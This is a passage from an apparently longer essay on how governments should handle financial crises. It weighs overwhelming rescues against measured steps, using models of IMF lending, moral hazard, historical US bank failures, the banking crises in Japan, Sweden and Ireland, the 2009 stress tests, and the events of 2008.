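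In the full model, the IMF may decide not to lend, but Corsetti and colleagues prove that a larger commitment still always makes lenders willing to stay even when the news is worse. The IMF also becomes willing to lend on worse news, because it knows that fewer lenders will run. Corsetti and colleagues also prove that giving the IMF better information has the same effect, because lenders who think a country is sound can then count on the IMF to agree and lend. An official creditor can therefore make up for some lack of money with better information.

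Supporters of overwhelming force reply that partial support can't save a country whose investments are really worth too little, and Corsetti and colleagues acknowledge that almost no historical crisis was purely a liquidity problem. Supporters can also point out that the model contains only one loan, so it can't show whether a small package that fails makes lenders less willing to trust the next one, which was Summers's complaint about Europe.

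The evidence from real IMF programmes is mixed, according to *Doing More With Less* (2020). Corsetti and Roubini (2004), in *Catalytic IMF Finance in Emerging Economies Crises*, studied eleven cases and were more optimistic. They found that partial packages could work, particularly in countries with low debts and a credible commitment to reform, but that larger packages worked better. The IMF may have offered more money to countries that already had better prospects, and eleven cases are too few to separate the effect of a larger package from the effect of those prospects.

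### Rescues and moral hazard

A lender that faces a 10 per cent chance of default, and would lose half its money, needs about 5 per cent extra interest to cover the expected loss. If it thinks a government will cover the loss four times out of five, it needs only about 1 per cent. The borrower can then finance risky projects too cheaply, and may borrow more than it otherwise would. The lender also has less reason to check how the money is used.

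In *Mexico*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, Hoskins and Coons (1995) made this case against the rescue that Geithner and Summers had worked on. Lee Hoskins had been president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Mexico had run into financial trouble around each of its previous four presidential elections, and American support had grown each time, from a $300 million loan in 1976–77 to offers of up to $1.85 billion in 1982, $3.5 billion in 1988 and $20 billion in 1995. Hoskins and Coons argued that the loans protected Mexican officials from the results of bad monetary policy and foreign investors from the results of careless lending, so the next crisis would be larger still.

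By the end of March 1995, Mexico had borrowed $17.1 billion and spent $14.7 billion of it repaying public debt, replacing dollar deposits withdrawn from its banks, and paying off Mexican companies' foreign debts. Most of the money therefore went quickly to creditors, while ordinary Mexicans bore the recession. This suggests that the rescue may have encouraged careless lenders more than careless governments.

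The growing loans don't prove that one rescue caused the next crisis. Hoskins and Coons themselves blame much of the trouble on politicians who kept money loose before elections, and those politicians might have done so even if they hadn't expected American help. Mexico's foreign debts also grew, so a similar crisis would have needed a larger loan anyway.

#### Why banks take the same risks

Moral hazard can also make banks behave alike. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) starts from the fact that many rescue tools are hard to target at particular banks. Low interest rates help banks with too much short-term debt, but they affect the whole economy, and much of the harm they do is the same however many banks need help. A government will therefore use them only when many banks are in trouble.

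Suppose a broad rescue costs society 50 and each bank failure costs 10. Letting three troubled banks fail costs less than a rescue, but letting eight fail costs more. A bank that takes a risk by itself may therefore be left to fail, while one that takes the same risk as everyone else can expect help. Farhi and Tirole conclude that it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". In their model, banks deliberately choose risks that will go wrong at the same time, the opposite of what ordinary financial theory predicts.

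This result is a problem for the doctrine of overwhelming force. Saving the strongest measures for systemic crises, as Bernanke and colleagues recommend, rewards banks for getting into trouble together, even though it seems like a sensible way to limit moral hazard.

However, Farhi and Tirole don't recommend a weaker rescue once a crisis has begun. They think officials in 2008 had few options by then and that governments should have limited banks' short-term debt beforehand. Breaking up large banks would not help in their model, because many small banks could still take the same risk. They also find that the best rescue includes broad measures such as cheap credit. These measures mostly attract banks that need to borrow, whereas direct payments waste money on banks that don't. This suggests that narrowly targeted help isn't always the more careful choice.

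#### The replies

Geithner, Bernanke and Paulson think moral hazard matters far less than a collapse, but they say the American government imposed tough terms, when it could, on the firms it helped. The terms could not be as tough when a programme needed strong banks to join as well as weak ones. The three men also consider it a dangerous illusion that a law against bailouts will prevent bailouts. Such a law will do little to make lenders careful beforehand if they expect a future government to break it in an emergency.

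Rescues can also improve behaviour. Morris and Shin (2006), in *Catalytic finance*, found that bailouts sometimes make governments more willing to carry out difficult reforms. Corsetti and colleagues explain why, using the example of a government deciding whether reform is worth the political damage. If a run will probably ruin the economy anyway, the government has little reason to reform. Support that makes a run less likely gives reform a better chance of succeeding. But if the country will probably be fine without reform, more support gives the government even less reason to attempt it.

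In one of their examples, the government does not reform when it can expect very little support, reforms when it can expect a moderate amount, and stops reforming when support exceeds a third of the country's foreign debt. In other examples, support either always discourages reform beyond a certain point or never does. Even where it discourages reform, a large rescue sometimes leaves the country better off, because the runs it prevents would have harmed it more than the lack of reform.

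Corsetti and Roubini saw no sign in their eleven cases that IMF programmes had made debtor governments less careful. That does not answer Hoskins and Coons's complaint about foreign investors, or Farhi and Tirole's about banks. The cost of a rescue doesn't measure moral hazard, because the damage may appear years later as loans that lenders would otherwise have refused. Supporters of measured steps can therefore reasonably count this damage against force, but they can't say precisely how large it is.

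### Learning by waiting

Officials who start small can see how the first step works before deciding on the next. Bernanke's golfer learns how lively the putter is from the first few strokes. Interest-rate setters similarly learn how the economy responds, so they can rely less on estimates of things they can't observe, such as how much the economy could produce at full capacity. A small step also does less damage than a large one if the first reports of a crisis turn out to be wrong.

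Waiting is most valuable when the large step is hard to undo. A government can enlarge a small lending programme within days, but if it guarantees all bank debt and then withdraws the guarantee, it may start the run it wanted to prevent. If it waits, it can still offer the guarantee later, as long as the banks survive until then.

A small step can also have a large effect if people expect more to follow. In the spring of 2004, the Fed was holding its main rate at 1 per cent but had suggested that it would raise the rate gradually. Long-term interest rates rose by a percentage point or more within a few months, before the Fed had raised its own rate. Bernanke used this to argue that gradual policy can be powerful, since investors act on the whole series of moves they expect, not just the first.

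This may answer Summers's criticism of "grudging incrementalism", because a government could take a modest step and say what it will do if the trouble continues. But investors believed the Fed partly because it had a record of following through and could raise rates on its own. A finance minister who promises a larger rescue may have to persuade a parliament before delivering it.

How quickly useful information arrives also matters. Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggested that the Fed responds promptly to each change in the economy and only appears gradual because the economy changes slowly. Later studies found that the Fed's own responses were gradual too, but his point is important in a crisis. A central bank can wait six weeks for new employment figures, but a bank facing a run may fail within six days, before officials learn what they needed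 to know.

Lenders are also learning while officials gather information. Corsetti and colleagues discuss a version of their model in which the IMF decides first and lenders see its decision before making their own. If lenders think the IMF is very well informed, they may ignore their own estimates and follow it, renewing their loans if it lends and withdrawing if it doesn't. In that case, an official who pauses to learn more may accidentally persuade lenders that the news is bad. Officials can reduce this risk by explaining why they are waiting, but they can't be sure lenders will believe them.

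### The choice as a formula

We can combine these considerations in a simple formula, which is only an illustration and not an estimate for any real crisis. Suppose using force now costs F, which includes public money, the harm from overshooting and any later moral hazard. A measured step costs m and fails with probability r. If it fails, officials still need force, and the delay has added damage D. The average cost of starting with a measured step is therefore

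m + r(F + D).

Force now is better when F is less than this, which means that

D > [(1 − r)F − m]/r.

The table shows how much damage delay has to do before force becomes the better choice. It assumes that a measured step costs 5.

| Chance that the first step fails | Threshold for D if force costs 100 | Threshold for D if force costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,800 | 280 |
| 0.2 | 375 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 |

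If the first step fails only one time in twenty, delay must do 18 times as much damage as the full cost of force to justify skipping that step. If it fails half the time, damage slightly smaller than the cost of force is enough. When force costs 100 and the first step is at least 95 per cent likely to fail, officials save money by skipping it even if delay does almost no harm. Corsetti and colleagues argue that partial support can work, which is a reason to think that r, the probability that the first step fails, is low.

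Force may cost much less than its headline sum if it takes the form of a promise that people believe. Suppose a guarantee costs 100 if lenders doubt it and nothing if they trust it, and there is an 80 per cent chance they will trust it. Its expected cost is then 20, which gives the much lower thresholds in the last column. Moral hazard adds to the cost of force, because even a promise that costs nothing today may encourage people to take more risks later.

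D can be extremely large if force might not work after a delay, and it has no upper limit if the possible loss has none. Suppose late force fails one time in ten and the resulting collapse costs 10,000. That alone adds 1,000 to D, which is enough to justify using force now if force costs 100 and the first step has a 20 per cent chance of failing, but not if the chance is 5 per cent. A collapse that costs 100,000 would add 10,000 to D and make force the better choice throughout the table.

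This reasoning can mislead officials if force also risks disaster. A huge rescue might frighten investors or make them doubt that the government can pay its own debts. Suppose immediate force has a 1 per cent chance of causing the collapse it was meant to prevent. A measured first step has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and late force would then have a 10 per cent chance of failing too. The collapse happens only if both fail, so its chance is 0.5 per cent. The measured step is therefore safer, and the case for it gets stronger the worse the collapse would be.

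The chance that a small first step fails (r) and the damage from delay (D) often rise together. When only a few firms are in trouble and their debts aren't due for years, a small step will probably work and delay does little harm. When many lenders can leave overnight, a small step is more likely to fail and each day of delay does more damage. Suppose the chance of failure is 5 per cent in a mild case and 50 per cent in a severe one, and the damage from delay is 100 and 1,000 respectively. If the first step costs 5, and force costs 100 and must follow if that step fails, starting with the small step costs an average of 15 in the mild case and 555 in the severe one. An official who can't tell which case it is should use force immediately if the chance of the severe one is more than about 16 per cent.

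## The case for dealing with bank losses first

Supporters of overwhelming force and of measured steps disagree about how much help banks need, and how soon. Some economists think both sides focus too much on the amount. If a bank has lost more than its capital, its creditors or taxpayers must bear the rest, and emergency loans and guarantees only put off deciding which. On this view, a rescue works when officials measure the losses and then either close the bank or make sure it gets enough capital to absorb them.

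### How delay adds to the losses

Suppose a bank owes $100 and its loans will bring in only $80. It can stay open with this $20 hole as long as depositors don't notice or the government guarantees their money. Its shareholders would get nothing if it closed today, so they have nothing to lose by gambling. A new line of business that is equally likely to gain $25 or lose $35 loses $5 on average, so a sound bank would turn it down. The owners of the insolvent bank would accept it, because a win leaves them with $5 and a loss falls entirely on other people. The expected loss to creditors or taxpayers would then grow from $20 to $27.50.

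Critics of guarantees call this "gambling to resurrect" a bank, according to Honohan and Klingebiel's World Bank study, *Controlling Fiscal Costs of Banking Crises*. Large creditors would normally refuse to fund such a bank, but a guarantee removes their reason to refuse. The bank may also keep lending to customers who can't repay, since cutting them off would force it to admit the loss. A rescue that only postpones dealing with the losses can therefore increase the final cost.

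### Why American banks failed

Much of the evidence for this view comes from *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which covers the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, of which 5,120 failed. The years before federal deposit insurance began in 1934 are the most useful, because if runs often destroy healthy banks, they should have done so then.

The banks that failed had usually been getting weaker for years. Their bad loans rose, their profits fell, and they relied more and more on funding that cost more than ordinary deposits. A simple statistical model could identify likely failures from published accounts and economic conditions. Given one bank that would fail within a year and one that wouldn't, the model would rate the first as riskier 86 per cent of the time in data from before deposit insurance, and at least 90 per cent in modern data. Failures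 would not be this predictable if runs struck sound banks at random.

However, runs might still have caused weak but solvent banks to fail. *Bank Failures*, a 2026 review by Correia, Luck and Verner, reports that before deposit insurance, the average failing bank lost 14 per cent of its deposits just before it closed. To find out whether such banks were already insolvent, the review looks at how much receivers, the officials who wind up failed banks, eventually collected from the banks' assets. They recovered an average of 75 cents for each dollar of debt, and 72 cents where there had been a run.

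The failure itself may have caused part of that shortfall, because a receiver may collect less on a loan than the banker who made it. If failure destroyed 20 per cent of the assets' value, assets that brought in 75 cents had been worth about 94 cents inside the bank, still less than the dollar it owed. On this assumption, Correia and colleagues calculate that runs on solvent banks could explain 22 per cent of failures before deposit insurance. If failure destroyed no value, the share falls to 8 per cent.

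Bank examiners at the time came to similar conclusions. They recorded a cause for more than 2,000 failures, mostly before 1929. They usually blamed a weak local economy, losses or fraud, and blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20. The Great Depression is a partial exception. At its height, more banks failed than you would expect from their earlier financial accounts, and failing banks lost more of their deposits, so panic may have mattered more in the worst crisis than in ordinary ones.

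#### Runs that banks survived

Studies of bank failures leave out banks that survived a run. To include them, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used large language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. About half of these banks survived. Among banks that had a run, those whose accounts put them in the weakest tenth failed 59 per cent of the time, while those in the strongest tenth seldom failed.

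Newspapers attributed 53 of the runs on nationally chartered banks to false rumours or confusion. These runs are the closest historical match to those in Diamond and Dybvig's model, and only 11 per cent of them ended in the bank's failure. Correia and colleagues found hidden losses at the banks that did fail. The database has some gaps, since newspapers covered large banks more closely, and published accounts could miss fraud or sudden losses.

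Some strong banks survived runs by borrowing from other banks or getting new capital from their owners. In 28 per cent of the runs that banks survived, they temporarily stopped paying out cash, often while examiners checked their books. The evidence therefore shows that sound banks can survive a run when they can get help or suspend payments, but not that they can survive without either option.

Central bank lending also helped. When panic struck in 1930, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta lent generously while its St Louis counterpart held back. Fewer banks closed in Atlanta's district, and business recovered faster there. But preventing a panic isn't enough. Correia and colleagues cite a study of 46 countries since 1870, which found that lending and output fell sharply after heavy bank losses even without bank runs.

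### Can a panic create the losses?

Officials who fought the 2008 crisis reply that a panic can create losses, through forced sales and the recession that follows. Early in 2009, the IMF estimated that American financial institutions might lose up to $2 trillion. Clark, Kabaker and Sachs (2018), former Fed and Treasury officials, describe their part in the rescue in *Bank Capital, Phase 2*. They believed these losses would depend partly on what the government did, and that a weak response would increase them.

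The American failure data can't easily rule out that earlier panics caused some of the banks' loan losses. A low recovery rate shows that a bank was insolvent when it closed, but it doesn't show why its borrowers defaulted. An examiner in 1932 might have been right to call a failed bank's loans worthless, but the borrowers might have repaid them if earlier panics had not deepened the Depression.

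But the average failing bank was already weaker than its competitors five years before it closed. Panic can't explain losses that came before it, so it probably worsens existing losses more often than it creates losses in a sound system. The reply is strongest in the worst crises, because so many borrowers get into trouble together.

The reply is also stronger when the firms in trouble are outside ordinary banking. A bank in 1893 could stop paying out cash for a few weeks and then reopen, but an investment bank that stops repaying its overnight loans is in default, and its lenders can sell its collateral immediately.

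Metrick and Rhee (2022), in *Broad-Based Capital Injection Programs*, surveyed 36 programmes and concluded that governments need different designs at different stages of a crisis. During the panic, new capital should reassure the people who lend to and trade with banks. Later, when banks are burdened with debt and bad loans, it should change how the banks behave. Japan, Sweden and Ireland show what can happen when a government deals with only one of these problems, or both.

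### Japan, Sweden and Ireland

#### Japan

Japanese share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and land prices about two years later. Banks had lent heavily against land, but supervisors let them keep bad loans on their books at close to full value in the hope that prices would recover. In 1996, the government spent ¥685 billion to wind up a group of failed mortgage lenders. The public was furious, and ministers became reluctant to ask for more money. That year, the government also temporarily guaranteed all bank deposits in full.

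In November 1997, Hokkaido Takushoku Bank and Yamaichi Securities, a large brokerage, failed. The Japanese government put ¥1.8 trillion into 21 banks in March 1998. Most of the big banks got similar amounts, however weak they were. The government nationalised two large lenders later that year and put another ¥7.5 trillion into banks in March 1999. Regulators didn't make the major banks value their bad loans more realistically until a new programme began in October 2002. In 2003, the government put nearly ¥2 trillion into another large bank, Resona.

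The economists Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap concluded in 2010 that these efforts had only partly succeeded until the economy began to recover in 2003. In earlier work with Ricardo Caballero, they had shown that banks kept lending to "zombies", companies that could not have survived without cheap credit. Healthy companies in the same industries invested less and hired fewer people. By about 2000, Japan had spent around 20 per cent of a year's GDP on its banks, according to Honohan and Klingebiel.

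#### Sweden

Sweden also had a property boom that collapsed around 1990. For about a year, the government dealt with banks one at a time, starting with Nordbanken, which it already mostly owned. On 24 September 1992, while the central bank was struggling to defend the krona, the government promised that every bank would meet its obligations. The promise covered depositors and other creditors but not shareholders.

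Banks that asked for help had to open their books to officials and outside experts, who valued their loans and property by common rules and forecast their losses. They then sorted the banks into those that could recover by themselves, those that needed temporary support and those with no future. The state took full ownership of Nordbanken and Gota Bank and moved many of their bad loans into separate companies that could sell them slowly. Some of the other large banks raised capital from private investors.

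The rescue cost about 4 per cent of GDP, and the state later recovered much of this by selling assets and bank shares. Parliament ended the guarantee in 1996. Sweden was also lucky that the rest of the world economy was fairly healthy and that a weaker krona helped its exporters.

#### Ireland

Irish property prices had been falling for more than a year when Anglo Irish Bank nearly ran out of cash in September 2008. Officials thought the country's banks were short of cash but solvent. On the night of 29–30 September, two weeks after Lehman failed, the government guaranteed nearly all the debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice Ireland's annual GDP. It included bonds that investors had already bought, so the government could not make those investors share the banks' losses while the guarantee lasted.

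The government nationalised Anglo Irish in January 2009 and set up an agency to buy the banks' property loans. The agency eventually paid about €32 billion for loans with a face value of €74 billion. Altogether, the state put about €64 billion into the banks, close to 40 per cent of a year's GDP. By November 2010, investors doubted that Ireland could pay its own debts, and it had to accept an €85 billion rescue programme with the European Union and the IMF.

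| | Japan | Sweden | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property prices began to fall | About 1991 | About 1990 | 2007 |
| Broad guarantee | 1996, for deposits | September 1992, for all bank debts | September 2008, for nearly all debts of six banks |
| Realistic valuation of bad loans | From 2002 | 1992–93 | 2009–11 |
| Public cost before recoveries | About 20% of GDP by 2000 | About 4% of GDP | About 40% of GDP |

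Sweden and Ireland both gave their banks enormous guarantees, so the guarantee alone can't explain why their results were so different. Sweden examined its banks' losses soon after giving the guarantee, while Ireland's valuations took much longer. But Ireland's losses were also far larger relative to its economy. Better valuations would have shown ministers how much they might have to pay and given them a reason to leave existing bondholders out of the guarantee, though the loans would still have been bad.

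*The Use of Blanket Guarantees in Banking Crises* warns that creditors may not believe a guarantee from a government with weak finances. Ireland's guarantee was believable at first, but the bank losses the government took on eventually damaged its own credit.

### What guarantees and open-ended support add to the bill

The IMF (2015) put the median direct cost of government intervention in banking crises over the previous three decades at 7 per cent of GDP. Costs varied widely, and Honohan and Klingebiel tried to find out how much of the variation came from governments' choices. They collected data on 40 crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 2000. For each crisis, they recorded whether the government had been strict or accommodating on several policies, and controlled for interest rates and falls in share prices.

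They counted support as open-ended if it lasted more than a year and exceeded the banks' total capital. The table shows their estimates for four accommodating policies. The middle column compares each policy with the strict alternative. A country whose policies match the sample average has a predicted bill of 6.7 per cent of GDP, and the last column shows the effect of fully adopting each policy on its own.

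| Policy | Increase in cost compared with the strict policy | Added to the average country's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended central bank support | 165% | 3.4% of GDP |
| Letting insolvent banks stay open | 121% | 5.6% of GDP |
| Recapitalising the same banks repeatedly | 112% | 5.2% of GDP |
| Unlimited guarantee | 56% | 1.5% of GDP |

The policies rank differently across the columns because many governments in the sample gave open-ended support or guarantees, so the average bill already includes much of the cost of those measures.

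These are correlations, and a severe crisis could easily lead a government to guarantee everything. Honohan and Klingebiel tested for this by predicting each country's policies from its corruption, its tradition of law and order, and the year its crisis began. They checked whether the predicted policies were also associated with higher costs, and got similar results.

This method works only if corruption affects the cost of a crisis solely through the rescue policy. Corrupt governments probably also let banks make worse loans beforehand, so the test only modestly supports a causal effect. Honohan and Klingebiel acknowledge that they had no good measure of how strictly countries had regulated banks before the crisis, and that a government that was lax before may also be lax afterwards.

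The estimate for guarantees is the weakest of the four and is not statistically significant in the equation behind the table. The study also treats a country as having a guarantee if state-owned banks held more than 75 per cent of the market, even if the government had promised nothing. A later study of 65 crises, *The fiscal costs of systemic banking crises*, also found higher costs where governments guaranteed bank debts, though this doesn't show whether guarantees raised the costs or costlier crises led to guarantees.

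Honohan and Klingebiel found no sign that spending more brought a faster recovery. Open-ended support was associated with longer crises and larger losses of output, and the other policies made no significant difference. *On the resolution of banking crises*, published by the Bank of England, reaches a similar conclusion about open-ended support, but also reports that early central bank lending and blanket guarantees stopped nearly all recent panics. The evidence is therefore stronger against supporting banks indefinitely than against emergency guarantees.

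Guarantees can still draw deposits to weaker banks. Denmark temporarily insured all deposits without limit during the global financial crisis. According to research that Correia and colleagues review, deposits flowed towards weaker banks with riskier loans, and those banks kept lending to less productive companies.

### The American stress tests of 2009

When President Obama took office in January 2009, the previous autumn's emergency lending, guarantees and capital injections into banks had halted the worst of the panic. But investors still thought many large banks might be insolvent. Obama told the advisers working on the rescue to "Do Sweden, not Japan", but they disagreed about what that meant.

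#### The argument over nationalisation

The argument peaked at a White House meeting on 15 March, over what to do with a hypothetical bank that needed so much public capital that the government would effectively own it. Geithner's Treasury wanted to take control and reduce the government's stake gradually. Summers, who directed the National Economic Council, wanted to restructure the bank immediately and get rid of its bad assets. He dismissed the Treasury's approach as "watchful waiting" for a patient who needed "radical surgery", according to Geithner's memoir, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *From Tim Geithner* (2014).

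Both men believed in overwhelming force. Summers thought it meant facing the losses and restructuring the banks at once. Geithner worried that if the government took over one large bank and imposed losses on its creditors, lenders would flee the others. He also objected that the government lacked the legal power to seize large banks pre-emptively, and that Summers's approach could take another $200 billion to $400 billion, more than remained in the rescue fund.

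Geithner's team also thought his critics misunderstood Sweden, which had spent two years trying other options. It nationalised only two of its six major banks, and only after guaranteeing the whole system. Geithner wanted to wait for the results of the stress tests already under way, because they would show which banks, if any, were insolvent. He did not rule out nationalising a bank later.

#### How the tests worked

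More than 150 supervisors and analysts examined 19 bank holding companies, each with over $100 billion in assets. They assumed a recession deeper than forecasters expected, with loan losses worse than those of the Great Depression. They counted the profits each bank would earn during that recession and estimated its loan losses over time, rather than assuming it would have to sell everything at panic prices.

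Each bank had to end the imagined recession with common equity, its shareholders' money, worth at least 4 per cent of its assets, weighted for risk. Suppose a bank has $1,000 of risk-weighted assets and $50 of common equity. If the recession would cause $90 of losses and the bank would earn $60 before them, it would end with $20. It needs $40, so it has to raise $20. Regulators set the requirement in dollars so that a bank couldn't meet it by lending less.

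The Fed published the results on 7 May. Nine banks needed a total of $178 billion more common equity, not counting GMAC, a car-finance company that the government was handling separately. They got some of this by converting existing securities into common shares and by earning more than expected in early 2009. After such adjustments, the nine banks and GMAC still had to raise about $75 billion. Clark and colleagues report that the nine banks met their entire requirement without new government money. Over the following year, the largest banks added more than $200 billion of common equity, according to Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018).

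The economy recovered slowly, and the Equitable Growth commentary argues that Summers was right to fear a lost decade. But the handling of the banks is only one possible cause of the slow recovery. Money and Banking also lists household debt, weak productivity growth and the limits of monetary policy once interest rates were near zero.

#### Why naming weak banks caused no runs

Some supervisors had feared that publishing results for each bank would start the runs they wanted to prevent. Singling out weak banks can make depositors suspicious of the rest, as happened in Indonesia in 1997. But in 2009 the Treasury had already promised to supply any capital that a tested bank needed and couldn't raise privately. Creditors who learned that a bank was short of capital therefore also knew that the Treasury would cover the shortfall.

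The Treasury had only about $100 billion left for this promise, but it could also convert about $200 billion of the capital it had already given banks into common equity. Private investors held about $300 billion more in large banks' securities, which could absorb losses before ordinary creditors did. The government made clear that it didn't want to impose losses on those creditors, and the FDIC was guaranteeing banks' new debts.

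The promise also made the results easier to believe. Supervisors who have no money to fix a weak bank have a reason to hide the weakness, and investors know it. With the Treasury's support, supervisors could report weaknesses honestly. Shareholders still had good reason to find private capital, because taking the government's money could leave them with a much smaller share of the bank.

Other policies helped too, including the Fed's very low interest rates and its purchases of securities, so we can't say how much of the recovery in bank shares came from the tests. The tests also don't show that officials should always publish losses before offering support, because the Treasury had promised support in February, three months before the results came out.

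## Whether hesitation made the 2008 crisis worse

Before the stress tests, American officials fought the crisis for more than a year, mostly one step at a time. They began by lending to banks on easier terms, then rescued individual firms, and put public capital into the banking system only after Lehman failed. Supporters of overwhelming force think this hesitation made the panic worse. Others blame how officials chose which firms to save, or how they presented the big rescue. The officials say that for most of that time they had no legal authority to use stronger measures.

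### From loans to takeovers

In December 2007, the Fed began auctioning loans to banks, which officials hoped would carry less stigma than borrowing from its ordinary lending window. They mainly wanted to lower the interest rates banks charged one another.

Economists usually measure that price with the Libor–OIS spread. Libor was the rate at which banks said they could borrow from one another without collateral, in this case for three months. The OIS rate reflects what traders expect overnight loans to cost over the same period. The spread is the extra interest lenders want for tying up their cash and for the risk that the borrower fails. It was about 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) until August 2007, when it jumped, and it mostly stayed between 50 and 100 for the next year.

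*The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses* (Taylor, 2009) argues that the Federal Reserve's auctions of loans to banks hardly moved the Libor–OIS spread. John Taylor, a Stanford economist best known for a formula for setting interest rates, and his colleague John Williams compared Libor with the rate on collateralized loans between banks. The gap between those rates moved closely with the Libor–OIS spread, which suggested that lenders were worried about borrowers failing, not about running short of cash. More central bank loans could not remove that worry. McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang studied the same auctions and concluded that they did reduce the spread.

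The next step was the rescue of Bear Stearns on Friday 14 March 2008. The Fed could lend to a firm outside banking only in "unusual and exigent" circumstances, under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. It had last done so in the 1930s. The law required five votes on a board of seven, but two seats were empty and one governor was travelling. As Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018) recount in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*, the other four used a provision passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which let the available members act if they were unanimous.

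To get JPMorgan to buy Bear Stearns, the Fed then lent about $29 billion against a pool of the firm's mortgage assets, and JPMorgan agreed to take the first $1 billion of any loss. Bear's shareholders lost most of their money, but its bondholders lost nothing. The Fed also began lending to other investment banks through a new programme, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility.

For a few months, measured steps seemed to work. The TED spread, the gap between Libor and the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, rose above 200 basis points in March and then fell below 100. Frederic Mishkin, a Columbia University economist who was on the Fed's board that summer, recalls in *Over The Cliff* (Mishkin, 2010) that there was even talk of raising interest rates to control inflation.

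#### Paulson's bazooka

The calm ended in July, when investors began to doubt Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On Sunday 13 July, Paulson asked Congress for the power to lend to the two companies and buy their shares, with no limit except the ceiling on the government's own debt. According to CNN, he told the Senate Banking Committee two days later that if people know you have a "bazooka in your pocket", you probably won't have to use it. That same day, Fannie's shares fell 27 per cent and Freddie's 26 per cent (Dimsdale, 2008). The proposal became law on 30 July, and the government took over both companies on 7 September.

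This case is some evidence against the view that a large enough promise will go unused. But the fall in the share prices is a poor test, because the promise was meant to reassure the companies' creditors. Shareholders had good reason to sell if the government might take most of the company in return for its help. Phillip Swagel, a Treasury official at the time, says in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that investors mostly believed the government backed the debt. Even so, the gap between the interest rates on Fannie's five-year debt and the Treasury's rose from about 65 basis points in early June to 94 on 5 September.

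The bigger problem was that both companies had lost too much for a promise alone to save them. It could keep creditors from running, but somebody still had to cover the losses. In late July, Paulson ordered a study of their books, and a team from the investment bank Morgan Stanley reported in August that both looked deeply insolvent. The government then committed up to $100 billion of capital to each and took a 79.9 per cent stake. On 23 September, Paulson told senators they could be "darn glad" they had given him the bazooka "because we needed it", according to a transcript from CNN (2008).

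### Four weeks in September and October

Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. The next day, the Fed rescued AIG, which had sold more than $400 billion of insurance against losses on securities, including some backed by subprime mortgages. Congressman Barney Frank mocked the change in policy, joking that the country should celebrate 15 September as "Free Market Day" because its commitment to the free market had lasted one day.

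The Reserve Primary Fund, a large money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. On 16 September, it could no longer pay its investors the full $1 they expected for each share, and they pulled out about 90 per cent of its assets. The run spread to other money market funds, from which investors withdrew a net $200 billion between 5 and 19 September. Those funds had been buying commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies issue to pay their bills. When the funds began hoarding cash, some industrial companies told the Treasury that they would soon run out of money.

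On 19 September, the Treasury guaranteed the money market funds. It had no power to spend money on a financial crisis, so it used a fund of about $50 billion that Congress had created to stabilise the dollar. Paulson also proposed the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which would spend $700 billion on banks' bad assets. The draft law was less than three pages long and contained nothing about oversight. In a Treasury statement, Paulson conceded that until then the government had acted "on a case-by-case basis".

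When the House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell 8.8 per cent, its largest one-day fall since October 1987, according to *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam, 2021). Congress passed a revised version on 3 October, but the following week was the worst in the history of the American stock market.

On 14 October, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead of their bad assets. Officials had decided that valuing the assets would take too long and that $700 billion would not buy enough of them. Nine institutions with about 55 per cent of US banking assets agreed to take a combined $125 billion at the same time, so that none would stand out as weak. Together with the FDIC's guarantee of new bank debt, the share purchases were the closest the United States had come to overwhelming force, and conditions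 in the interbank market began to improve.

### Which day broke confidence

Many accounts of the crisis treat Lehman's failure as the turning point. Swagel admits the Treasury should have known that foreign investors weren't prepared for it. Mishkin thinks AIG's collapse, the run on the Reserve Primary Fund and the struggle over TARP were each at least as important. Taylor doubts that the decision to let Lehman fail was the cause at all, noting that the Libor–OIS spread did not move far out of its usual range until more than a week later.

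The table combines Taylor's description of that spread with Mishkin's figures for the TED spread, all in basis points.

| Date in 2008 | Event | Libor–OIS spread (Taylor) | TED spread (Mishkin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Before Lehman's failure | 50 to 100 | About 100 |
| 15 September | Lehman files for bankruptcy | Rises slightly | |
| 16 September | The Fed rescues AIG | Falls slightly | |
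| 17 September | Run on money market funds | Rising | Over 300 |
| Following days | Guarantee of the funds, first word of TARP | Rising, but not far above the past year's range | Falls by about 100 |
| 23 September | Paulson and Bernanke defend TARP in the Senate | Begins a steady climb | |
| Around 10 October | The worst week for shares | About 350 | Over 450 |

Taylor thinks the Senate hearing frightened investors by showing them that the government had no worked-out plan and that conditions were much worse than they had thought. Investors also couldn't tell why the government had saved Bear Stearns and AIG but not Lehman, or how it would choose next time. In a survey that November, 94 per cent of securities firms and banks said TARP's operations lacked clarity. Taylor had asked in July for published rules on when the government would help. In a later chapter, *Causes of the Financial Crisis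 and the Slow Recovery*, he blamed an "ad hoc bailout policy", along with mistakes in monetary policy and regulation.

The TED spread, by contrast, tripled within two days of Lehman's failure, partly because frightened investors rushed to buy Treasury bills. Such a rush pushes down the interest rate on the bills, which widens the TED spread even if banks charge one another the same as before. The spread therefore measures general fear well but banks' distrust of each other less precisely. The break appears in the TED spread in the week of 15 September, a week earlier than in Libor–OIS.

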